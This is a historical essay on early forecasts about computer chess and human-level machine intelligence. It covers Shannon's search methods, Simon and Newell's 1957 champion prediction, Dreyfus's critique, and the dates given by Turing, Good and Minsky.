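# Early predictions about computer chess and general machine intelligence, and how they turned out

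## Why chess was taken as a test of machine intelligence

Computer chess is the design of machines and programs that play chess. The field is nearly as old as the electronic computer, and in its early decades it was part of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do what takes intelligence when people do it. From the 1950s to the 1970s, several founders of AI, some of their critics and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted when a chess machine would beat the best human players and what such a machine would be like. Some of them also predicted when there would be human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the intellectual work an ordinary adult can do across all fields. Many writers now call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a narrow program, meaning one that does only one kind of task, beat the world champion, Garry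 Kasparov, in a match.

### What chess had to offer

The British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, was among the first to work on computer chess. He and his colleague David Champernowne devised a set of playing rules, "Turochamp", before any machine could run it, and Turing simulated the program by working out its moves on paper. Accounts differ on the date. A timeline in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* puts the first game in 1948, while Tony Marsland's short history of computer chess, in a volume with a preface by Thompson (1990), places the hand simulation in the 1950s. Turing's own article on chess, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), came out in 1953.

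Chess also appears in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposes judging a machine by its answers to written questions. In a sample exchange, the questioner asks for a sonnet, then a sum, then a move in a simple chess endgame. The respondent declines to write the sonnet but finds the checkmate after fifteen seconds. Chess is one of several topics an interrogator might raise in this test.

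Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories engineer who founded information theory, gave chess a larger part. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance. He wanted it as a wedge, a way into harder problems of the same sort: translating between languages, logical deduction, designing circuits, even orchestrating a melody. He had four reasons for starting with chess:

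- the rules define the allowed moves and the goal sharply;
- the game is neither trivial nor too hard for a satisfactory solution;
- people generally hold that skilful play requires thinking;
- its separate squares and moves suit a digital machine.

Later forecasters relied on the reason about thinking. Shannon wrote that a chess machine would force people either to admit that mechanised thinking is possible or to narrow what they mean by "thinking", but he did not say which they would do.

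Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote a chess program in the late 1950s, went further, holding that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Their interest was partly psychological. According to *Computer Chess*, an article from about 1993 in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, they meant their program to imitate the way grandmasters play, and it needed more than an hour for each move.

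People outside the laboratories held a similar view. A columnist in The Spectator (1955) imagined a machine that chose a good move by scoring development, space and pawn structure and adding up the scores. He wrote that such a machine would be doing the equivalent of what people normally regard as thought. He did not believe anyone could build it, but admitted he might be wrong.

Chess was taken as a test of machine intelligence because people need thought to play it well, so it seemed that a machine that plays well must contain something that serves the same function as thought, and that its builders will have learned what thought is. The step from good play to thought is weak, because a machine might find good moves by a method that no person could follow. The way a program chooses a move shows how open that possibility was, even in 1950.

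### How a program chooses a move

In principle, chess has a perfect solution. The game involves no chance and both players can see everything, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. A machine could find out which by following every line of play to the end and working backwards. Shannon calculated that no machine could do this in practice. He assumed that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that took a millionth of a second per line would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

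So the program has to stop early and estimate. It looks ahead a certain distance through its own possible moves, the replies to them, its answers to those replies and so on. Programmers call this game-tree search, because the possibilities branch at every turn. At the end of each branch the program applies an evaluation function, a formula for scoring a position that it does not search further. Shannon's illustration, in a shortened notation, was:

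f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's number minus Black's: k for kings, q for queens, r for rooks, b for bishops, n for knights, p for pawns, w for weaknesses (doubled, backward and isolated pawns) and m for legal moves. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, one more isolated pawn than Black, and ten more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, an advantage for White worth two and a half pawns. Shannon called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 his own rough estimates. The king's value of 200 is large enough to outweigh everything else, so the formula covers checkmate.

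The program then works back up the tree from these scores to choose its move. Shannon gave a small example with three moves for White and three replies to each, making nine final positions. Black will choose whichever reply is worst for White, so each White move is worth the lowest of its three scores. Those minimums are +1, −7 and −6, so White picks the move worth +1. A deeper search alternates in the same way, taking the minimum wherever Black is to move and the maximum wherever White is. This method is usually called minimax.

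Shannon also saw that the formula gives a worthless score in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula shows White a queen ahead. The program should therefore apply it only in quiet positions, where no exchange is under way.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Looking ahead in chess is difficult because the number of possible lines of play grows exponentially with depth. If each position offers B moves and the program looks D half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side), there are B^D lines. With 35 moves per position, a little above Shannon's figure of 30, looking four half-moves ahead gives 35 × 35 × 35 × 35, or about 1.5 million lines.

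Most of those lines cannot affect the choice, and alpha-beta pruning is a method for skipping them. In Shannon's small tree, the program examines White's first move and all three replies, and finds the move worth +1. If the first reply it tries against the second move scores −7, Black can hold that move to −7 or lower. White will not play it, whatever the other two replies are worth, because the first move gives +1, so the program drops it. If the first reply tried against the third move scores −6, the program drops that move too. It has then evaluated five positions where plain minimax evaluates nine, and it has chosen the same move.

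In a deeper tree, the program tracks alpha, the best score its own side has already secured, and beta, the best the opponent has secured. It abandons any line whose score cannot fall between them. The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves, ranging from nothing in the worst order to the maximum when it always tries the best move first.

In the best case, a program searching four half-moves must check two sets of lines. To show that the chosen move is worth at least its score, it must check every reply at both of the opponent's turns but only one move at each of its own, which gives 35 × 35, or 1,225 lines. To show that no other move is worth more, it must check all of its own moves at both turns but only one good reply to each, which gives another 1,225. One line belongs to both sets, so the total is 2,449 instead of 1.5 million. With perfect move ordering, a program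 can search eight half-moves by checking about 3 million lines, only twice as many as four half-moves require without pruning.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits the method to Newell and Simon and, independently, to John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno. Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) dates its use in chess programs to after about 1958. Shannon did not have the method, which partly explains his view of what a chess program should do.

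### Searching everything or searching selectively

Shannon called a program type A if it follows every line of play to the same fixed depth, and he thought such a program would be slow and weak. Searching three moves by each side would require about a billion evaluations. Even at a very optimistic million evaluations per second, a single move would take more than 16 minutes. The program would also stop at its fixed depth even in the middle of a check or an exchange.

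People play differently. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in one case Shannon cited, the master considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all. Shannon's type B program borrows from this approach. It adds a function that tests whether a position is quiet enough to evaluate, so that the program can follow forcing lines for up to ten moves. Another function rates whether each move is worth exploring, with checks, captures and attacks rated highest. This filter can wrongly discard a move that only looks bad, such as one that leaves a piece where the opponent could take it but would be worse off for doing so.

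Shannon thought a program built on the hundreds or thousands of standard situations that a master recognises would be much more efficient, if anyone could spell them out exactly enough. But he also wrote that the design should suit the computer's strengths, speed and accuracy, and should therefore use more "brutal calculation" than a human would. Programmers later used the similar term "brute-force search" for examining nearly all moves to some depth, relying on speed more than on picking promising moves.

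According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective search (type B) was the more popular design for two decades, until faster machines and better algorithms made brute-force search (type A) stronger in the 1970s. Newell and Simon still favored selective search in 1976. They observed that programs sometimes grew trees of a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Master-level play seemed to need about 50,000 stored patterns. They granted that no theory ruled out good chess by brute force, but years of modest results had made it look much less promising than at the start.

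That judgement did not hold up for long. In the 1980 world computer championship, a program called Belle convincingly beat its rival Chaos in a playoff. Marsland, in the volume with Thompson's preface, thought this was perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of chess knowledge, an idea that AI researchers had been slow to accept. Cray Blitz, the 1983 champion, began as a selective program. Its programmers moved away from selective search once they had a faster computer, because the time saved by discarding moves had often not been worth the risk.

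### Measuring playing strength

Chess had one more attraction for anyone who wanted to forecast. Tournament players carry a number, the Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo, and a program that plays rated opponents can earn one too. Only the gap between two ratings matters. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

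where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. With a 200-point lead the exponent is −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over ten games the stronger player should expect between seven and eight points. That is a clear superiority, but it leaves the weaker player a fair share of wins and draws.

Few other problems in AI came with a scale like the chess rating. Dr. Dobb's noted that speech, robotics and common-sense reasoning lacked any such measure, and that devising one was part of the problem. The rating records only results, so two programs with the same rating may choose their moves in entirely different ways, and the rating does not measure what either program could do outside chess.

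### Three claims in one prediction

A prediction about chess machines can include claims about when a machine will win, how it will play, and what the win will show about general intelligence. Match results settle when a machine wins, and examining the winning program shows how it plays. To judge the claim about general intelligence, one has to test whether that program, or the ideas in it, can do anything besides play chess.

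Forecasters often failed to separate different claims, such as when a computer would become champion and what method it would use, and a forecaster could be right about one and badly wrong about another. Simon and Newell gave an explicit date in 1957, when they forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Their 1976 argument against brute force was about method, and it would have been just as mistaken if the 1957 forecast had come true on time.

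In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people, which he considered impossible. He therefore predicted that a computer would never beat the world champion, because he assumed that doing so required general intelligence. Deep Blue beat him eight years later without being able to do any of those other things, which showed that his assumption was wrong.

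Others had begun to doubt that link before Deep Blue played. In 1990 an article in Scientific American put Shannon's choice more bluntly, saying that a successful machine would prove either that thinking can be modelled or that chess does not involve thinking. That year Thompson expected a machine to beat the world champion, and hoped that the board game Go would serve AI "where chess has failed". The article in Dr. Dobb's kept the three claims apart better than most. It forecast a win within a few years and expected brute force to achieve it, but its answer to what the win would mean for the rest of AI was "Sadly, not much", since the same approach would not carry over to robotics or expert systems.

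## Simon and Newell's 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion

Herbert Simon announced the forecast on 14 November 1957, in an after-dinner talk to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The society's members apply mathematics to running organisations. Simon had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

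Simon called a problem well structured if someone could state it in numbers and solve it by a known procedure. Most executive decisions do not meet this definition. A manager drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has to choose words, and there is no known procedure for doing so. Simon claimed that computers could now begin to tackle such problems by using heuristics, rules of thumb that direct a search towards promising possibilities without guaranteeing an answer.

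The blog Conversable Economist reprints long passages of the talk, which show how little evidence Simon had for his forecast. One program had learned to distinguish the letter O from A, and another designed small electric motors. A third played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. At the University of Illinois, a computer called ILLIAC composed music that Simon believed used Palestrina's counterpoint. He warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

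Simon's main example was the Logic Theorist, a program that he, Newell and Cliff Shaw had written to find proofs in symbolic logic. Simon (1997) recalled in *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, that they had worked it through by hand by December 1955 and had it running on a computer in the summer of 1956. The program started from the theorem and worked back towards the axioms, choosing steps that reduced the difference between what it had and what it needed. The three men listed it as co-author of a paper, which the Journal of Symbolic Logic rejected, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

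On this basis Simon predicted that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
- most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

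Simon added that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser (2016), who read the original texts of many early AI forecasts, found it unclear what Simon meant by this. Simon gave no date for this prediction, but he did give one three years later when he forecast that machines would do "any work that a man can do".

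### Bellman's objection

The mathematician Richard Bellman, who had introduced the optimisation method called dynamic programming a few years earlier, objected in the same journal. His *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958) opens with the joke that anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet in his own time should follow the "Principle of Optimism" and never make a negative prediction.

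Bellman also had a serious complaint, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote. He called it irresponsible of Simon to say that machines think, learn and create without stating what those words mean when they describe a machine. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them in turn. They said they had not explained the words because they meant exactly what people mean when they use them to describe human beings.

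Bellman's complaint also applies to the predictions. People can agree on who the world chess champion is, but Simon did not say how important a theorem had to be or how many critics had to like the music.

Hans Berliner, a strong player who later wrote chess programs himself, objected on more practical grounds. In a recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki, he says he laughed at the forecast because he knew too much about chess and saw nothing in Simon and Newell's program that could lead even to master-level play. His memory is not exact, since he dates the talk to 1956 and the main article on the program came out only in 1958, after the forecast. But he was right that the program would not lead to master-level play.

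### What the NSS program could do

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the forecast's best-known critic, collected the published record of early chess programs in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a program that played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board and could beat a beginner. The next year Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Computer chess was at this stage when Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

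Newell, Shaw and Simon described their own chess program, known as NSS after their initials, in 1958. It drew on a design that Newell had published in 1955 but never built, for a machine that would set itself goals and stop searching once it found a good enough move. NSS still had bugs in 1958, and they could say little about how it played, although they thought it was good in the opening. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. The Chessprogramming wiki repeats a story that NSS beat a secretary who had learned the rules an hour before. The story may not be reliable, because it puts the program on an IBM 704, and NSS ran on RAND's Johnniac. In 1963 the three men rated the Los Alamos program, Bernstein's and their own as roughly equal, and mediocre.

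Simon later complained that critics who enjoyed the story of the ten-year-old had missed the purpose of NSS, which he and his colleagues built to show that a highly selective search, guided by heuristics and goals, could produce intelligent behaviour in a complex task. That is a fair defence of NSS as an experiment. It is a weaker defence of the forecast, because the forecast also required selective search to produce strong play, and NSS provided no evidence that it would.

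### Dreyfus's critique

The RAND Corporation, the California research institute where Newell and Shaw had begun their work, hired Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate the AI research that Newell and Simon led. Brey (2001) recounts that Newell and Simon vigorously criticised his report and that RAND released it over their objections.

Dreyfus quoted all four predictions and then reviewed the field. He wrote scathingly that no program could play "even amateur chess" and that only two years remained before the predicted championship. The only improvement he could find in the nine years since Los Alamos was that machines now played badly on a full-sized board.

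Dreyfus started his explanation from how people play, using a record of a player thinking aloud that Newell and Simon had used as evidence for their theory. The player first notices that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended, and only then works through moves and replies. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working-through "counting out". A program can count out, but Dreyfus doubted that zeroing in was just fast, unconscious counting. He argued that if the unconscious counting were quick and accurate, the player would have no reason to switch to counting slowly and consciously, and if it were not, continuing the same process more slowly should not help. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board, at the edge of the player's attention, make one area look promising.

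He also argued that nobody could write the rules a selective program would need, such as a rule for when a piece is in danger. That depends on what defends the piece, who is ahead, who is attacking and whether a checkmate is coming. Defining some of those things exactly requires knowing which pieces are in danger, so the definition is circular. A crude definition avoids the circularity but leads to crude play. A human player avoids this problem because he makes his idea of danger only as precise as the current move requires.

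Dreyfus therefore put chess, along with Go, in a class of activities that have exact rules but too many possibilities to enumerate. He thought digital computers could make only slight progress on these activities and none on everyday matters such as understanding ordinary language. Significant progress on either would require a different sort of machine, whose only known prototype was the brain. He also rejected the idea that progress at search was progress towards general intelligence, writing that by that reasoning the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

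The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. A program by Hao Wang, which used no heuristics, proved all 52 in under five minutes. Dreyfus remarked in a footnote that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, including in chess, those without had done as well or better. He used this against Newell and Simon. He could also have taken it as a sign that a machine might come to play chess well by counting out possible moves alone, but he believed the number of possibilities grew too fast for that.

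Muehlhauser considers this the most substantive early criticism of AI and guesses he would have found it persuasive at the time.

### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Dreyfus lost badly to Mac Hack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher there, had arranged the game. The newsletter SIGART printed the moves, and its only comment was Dreyfus's own statement that no chess program can play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the chess programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

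His protest is reasonable as a reading of that one sentence. But he had also predicted that digital computers would soon reach the boundary of what they could do, and Mac Hack's general standard of play is stronger evidence against that than its one win over Dreyfus. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) described the program as playing creditable tournament chess and asked whether Dreyfus would count that as a significant development. If so, Dreyfus had been wrong about chess, and his way of locating the boundary was unreliable. If not, the boundary lay somewhere beyond the ability of most human players, and researchers were not deluded in carrying on.

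Papert's reply is angry, and much of it concerns Dreyfus's competence. Its best arguments are about why the early programs were weak. They had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. Each had taken less work than a new programming language. They also ran on what Papert called puny machines, and Dreyfus had never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

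Papert also disputed Dreyfus's claim that checkers programs did better than chess programs because in checkers one can explore all possibilities as far as twenty moves ahead. Papert assumed five legal moves in each position, fewer than the seven he thought typical. Twenty moves then give 5²⁰ lines of play, or about 95 trillion. A computer that examined a million lines a second would need three years to choose one move. So checkers programs could not examine every possibility either, and the two games differed only in degree.

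Dreyfus accused Simon of hiding his difficulties by implying, in a 1962 article, that the chess prediction had nearly come true. Papert had the stronger case in disputing this charge. The article was about rules that helped people find checkmating combinations, and within months Simon and his colleagues published a description of their own program as mediocre.

Papert wrote that any program that does just one thing well is at best "more like an idiot ...". He did not claim that a strong chess program would be intelligent, and on this point his view was close to Dreyfus's.

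Dreyfus was right that the chess programs of 1965 were far below championship level and that people do not find their candidate moves by running through the alternatives. He was also right that a good method for searching a chess tree would not by itself produce a machine that understood language. He was wrong that a digital computer could not play strong chess without something like zeroing in. Simon shared part of that mistake, since both men believed that a strong player had to be highly selective about which moves to consider. Simon expected programmers to find rules for selecting them, while Dreyfus thought no such rules existed.

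### What became of the four predictions

The ten years ended on 14 November 1967, when Tigran Petrosian was world chess champion and Mac Hack had only just begun to play in tournaments against amateurs. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in May 1997, thirty-nine and a half years after the talk and about thirty years after the deadline. Deep Blue never held the world title, but Simon had made an exception for rules that bar machines, so the match win is enough to count the prediction as fulfilled, though late.

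It is harder to say whether the forecast about a theorem came true. The candidate people discussed before 1967 was a proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Take a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, and compare it with its mirror image, ACB. AB matches AC, the angle at A is common to both and AC matches AB, so the two triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. School textbooks usually draw an extra line first. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby credited the proof to a geometry program by Herbert Gelernter and thought it settled for good whether a machine could produce something new. Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus had given the proof around AD 300. According to Papert, the rules that led to it were Marvin Minsky's, and people had carried them out by hand in 1956, before Gelernter had a program. The theorem itself was not new either. Gelernter wrote in 1960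 that hardly an expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so by 1963.

Later candidates for the predicted theorem are stronger. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check a huge number of cases. The theorem is important, but the two mathematicians designed the proof, and the conjecture was more than a century old. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The machine found this proof itself, but people had posed the question, and few outside the subject had heard of it. If any real open problem counts as important, the prediction came true in 1996, 29 years late. Requiring the machine to "discover" the theorem, by thinking of it in the first place, would make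 the date later.

Simon also predicted that critics would accept music written by a computer as having "considerable aesthetic value". He told his audience that a competent judge had already found ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting. On a loose reading, that fulfilled the prediction, but one judge's interest is less than acceptance by critics. ILLIAC's pieces are remembered mostly for having come first. A better candidate is EMI, a program that David Cope began in the 1980s and that imitated composers such as Bach, but it too came well after 1967.

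The psychology prediction failed by its date. Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain that few psychologists could use a computer. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had one, but 56 of the 83 hours it ran in an average week of 1965–66 were spent on debugging and maintenance, and as late as 1969 the centre had done no simulations of thinking. At Carnegie, Simon's own university, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit felt pushed and stayed with behaviourism. The idea that thinking is computation spread in the late 1970s, once psychologists had small computers of their own. If any theory that describes the mind as processing information counts, Simon was right about where psychology was heading but expected the change too soon. However, "most theories in psychology" covers subjects such as personality and child development, and it is hard to argue that most theories in them ever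 took the form of programs.

### Simon's own verdict

Simon lived to see Deep Blue win. On 24 September 1998, William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, emailed him to ask for a citation for his chess prediction. Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". Joking that "some people never seem to learn", he said he would make them again for the same reasons if he were in an equivalent position today.

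Simon gave each of his predictions ten years to come true, and at most the one about music did, only on its most generous reading. The predictions hold up better without the deadline, because machines did eventually beat the world chess champion and prove theorems that people had failed to prove. But predicting that these things would happen some day is a much weaker claim than the one Simon made to his audience.

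In later years, Simon also defended such predictions to Berliner as good for science because they galvanise a field towards important goals. This defence has some merit, since Simon's university, which became Carnegie Mellon, was the home of the chess machines HiTech and Deep Thought, and people who had worked on Deep Thought went on to build Deep Blue. But the forecast may have had little to do with that work. Berliner, who went there as a student in 1969 at Simon's suggestion, said that Greenblatt's work had encouraged him to write a chess program. The defence also cannot show that Simon foresaw anything, because a forecast can motivate researchers whether or not it comes true.

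His reasons did not hold up well either. He expected a champion because he thought heuristics were about to give computers something like human judgement, but Deep Blue relied mainly on speed. Simon was pleased anyway. Berliner remembered him cheering for the computers from then on, even when their play did not match his psychological account of how people play.

### Computing power, method or effort

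Simon's forecast allowed far too little time for computing power to grow. If computer speed doubles every two years, which is only a rough guide to the period, it grows 32-fold in ten years and about a millionfold in forty. With perfect alpha-beta pruning and 35 moves in each position, a program needs about 35 times the work to look two half-moves further ahead. Faster computers would therefore have let a brute-force program look a little less than two half-moves further ahead after the ten years that Simon allowed, and nearly eight after the forty years that it took. No plausible improvement in machines between 1957 and 1967 could have produced a champion by brute force.

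Simon, though, was relying on heuristics instead of brute force, and he expected them to make up for the slow machines. This was the larger misjudgement, because the ten-year date depended on it and programmers never found heuristics good enough to compensate for slow hardware at championship level.

Lack of effort explains part of the failure. Dreyfus believed that much time and energy had gone into chess for almost no return, but by his own account NSS went five years without improvement, and Simon recalled that he, Newell and Shaw had increasingly turned to separate projects. Mac Hack showed what one capable programmer with good tools could do in a short time. More work of that kind might have produced a decent tournament player several years earlier. It would hardly have produced a champion by 1967, because the extra programmers would have had the same slow machines and lacked the same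 rules. Berliner, who spent years trying to make a computer play in the human style, concluded that this had been hopeless until neural networks could learn.

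## Early forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, 1950 to 1973

Most people who forecast human-level AI between 1950 and 1973 did not say how anyone would recognise it, so their forecasts are harder to interpret than Simon's forecast about chess. Some were about machines that could do people's jobs, others were about machines far cleverer than any person, and Turing's was about how machines would do in a five-minute conversation.

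### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed a test called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play well enough that the average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

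Turing expected a machine to fool the interrogator in at least three games out of ten. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would do so in about five out of ten, because the interrogator could only guess. His standard was also much lower than human-level AI, since a machine might chat plausibly for five minutes and still be unable to do a day's work in any occupation.

Turing counted storage in binary digits, so 10⁹ digits is about 125 megabytes. He thought that engineers would be able to build a store that size and that writing the program would be harder. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could fill the store in fifty years if they threw nothing away (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion). He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it.

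Turing was right about the hardware, because an ordinary desktop computer had that much memory in 2000. But no program had met his 70 per cent threshold in open conversation by then. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations at the Royal Society in London. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor answers. Taken literally, Turing's forecast was about 14 years too early. Discounting Goostman because of the pose adds roughly another decade, until language models passed more convincingly.

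*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* describes Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, as his fullest and most confident statement that computers would come to rival human intelligence. He may have had a reason to sound confident. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper, said that Turing meant it as propaganda to make philosophers and scientists take intelligent machines seriously. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked about a match between a person and a machine with no questions barred, and Turing answered that it would take at least 100 years. That test is harder than the one in the 1950 paper and closer to human-level AI, and the earliest date he gave for it, 2052, has not yet come.

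### I. J. Good's moving dates

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a remark of 1951 in which Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people soon after they appeared. Turing did not say when. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with him during the war, offered several dates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, collects them:

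- In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He added a condition, that someone would build it within a century at all, which he thought likely.
- In 1962 he guessed 1978.
- In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
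- In 1970 he predicted such a machine for "c. 1994 ± 10".

Between his first forecast in 1959 and his last in 1970, Good moved his central date for the machine about fifteen years later, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1959.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were in human form. A machine equal to a baby would then cost many times as much as the lizard machine, and one equal to the baby Newton only a little more. Good predicted that people would educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and that science would then develop explosively.

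This argument ranks the steps by difficulty but doesn't date any of them. If the lizard is the hard part, the timing depends on how soon someone can build one, and Good said little about that beyond saying that work on AI would probably grow exponentially for about eight years. He was more explicit about cost. He started from the ten billion neurons of the human cortex, with perhaps a hundred branches each, and arrived at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought this might be too high, because electronic parts would work about a million times as fast as neurons.

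Good's dates for ultraintelligence also apply to human-level AI, because he thought there was hardly any gap between the two. B. V. Bowden, who had edited an early book on computers, said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good (1966) replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent by spending twice as much.

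The guesses of 1978 and 1994 were wrong, as was the outer limit of 2004. The 1965 statement is harder to fault because it called the outcome only more probable than not, and such outcomes often fail to happen. Good acknowledged his uncertainty, introducing the 1978 date with the words "For what it is worth" and allowing that machines might never do more than retrieve information, translate and write uninspired poetry. He did better on method, suspecting that clever programming might not be enough and that engineers might have to build brain-like networks and train them with rewards, as one trains a baby. Today's leading systems do learn using artificial neural networks, though these run as programs on digital computers.

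### Simon in 1960, Minsky in 1961 and 1967

Simon's 1960 forecast is probably the most quoted. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon leaves plenty of work to people in the same passage.

Simon expected employers to divide work between people and machines by comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and lays bricks twice as fast. The employer should use the machine for the accounts and the person for the bricklaying, even though the machine is faster at both. Simon thought people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in manual work in rough surroundings, operating machinery such as earth-movers, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

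The context shows that Simon was not forecasting mass unemployment, but it does little to weaken his technical claim. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do all of them, and Simon made the two points separately, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". The technical claim had failed by 1980, when machines could do only a small part of the work people did. His list of jobs that would stay with people has proved much more accurate.

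Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, was more guarded at first. In 1961, at age 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" and that he believed Simon agreed. The word "may" makes this almost impossible to refute. If he meant "will", the forecast was wrong about his own lifetime, because machines had not surpassed us in general intelligence when he died in 2016.

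By 1967 Minsky no longer qualified his forecast with "may". He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". A generation is 25 or 30 years, so the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The forecast was wrong. In 1997 a program that could only play chess beat the world champion, but no machine could yet hold a sensible conversation or follow an ordinary newspaper story as a human reader does.

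### The quotation in Life magazine

A much bolder forecast is often attributed to Minsky. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky had promised "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would be a genius a few months after it began to educate itself. That would put human-level AI between 1973 and 1978.

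Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal as soon as the article came out, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser could not find the rebuttal and was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy.

The denial alone would not settle the matter, because people sometimes deny remarks they regret. But Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, separately complained that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said that his team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything. Yet Darrach opens the article by following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour as it looks into rooms, finds a block on a platform and fetches a ramp to reach it. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that in reality the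 robot could barely manage straight corridors.

Darrach makes other errors that are easy to check. He gets the robot's name wrong (it was Shakey) and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He credits one checkers program with beating all but a few of the world's best players, but Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, put the best-known checkers program, Arthur Samuel's, at the level of a good county player. Darrach also expected Mac Hack, the chess program that had beaten Dreyfus, to "master the masters" in four or five years, but it did not.

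The quotation should not count as Minsky's forecast. Unnamed researchers supposedly found his timetable a little wishful and said "give us 15 years", but that should not count as a forecast either. Minsky's optimism is already clear from the sentence he published in 1967.

### The cautious voices

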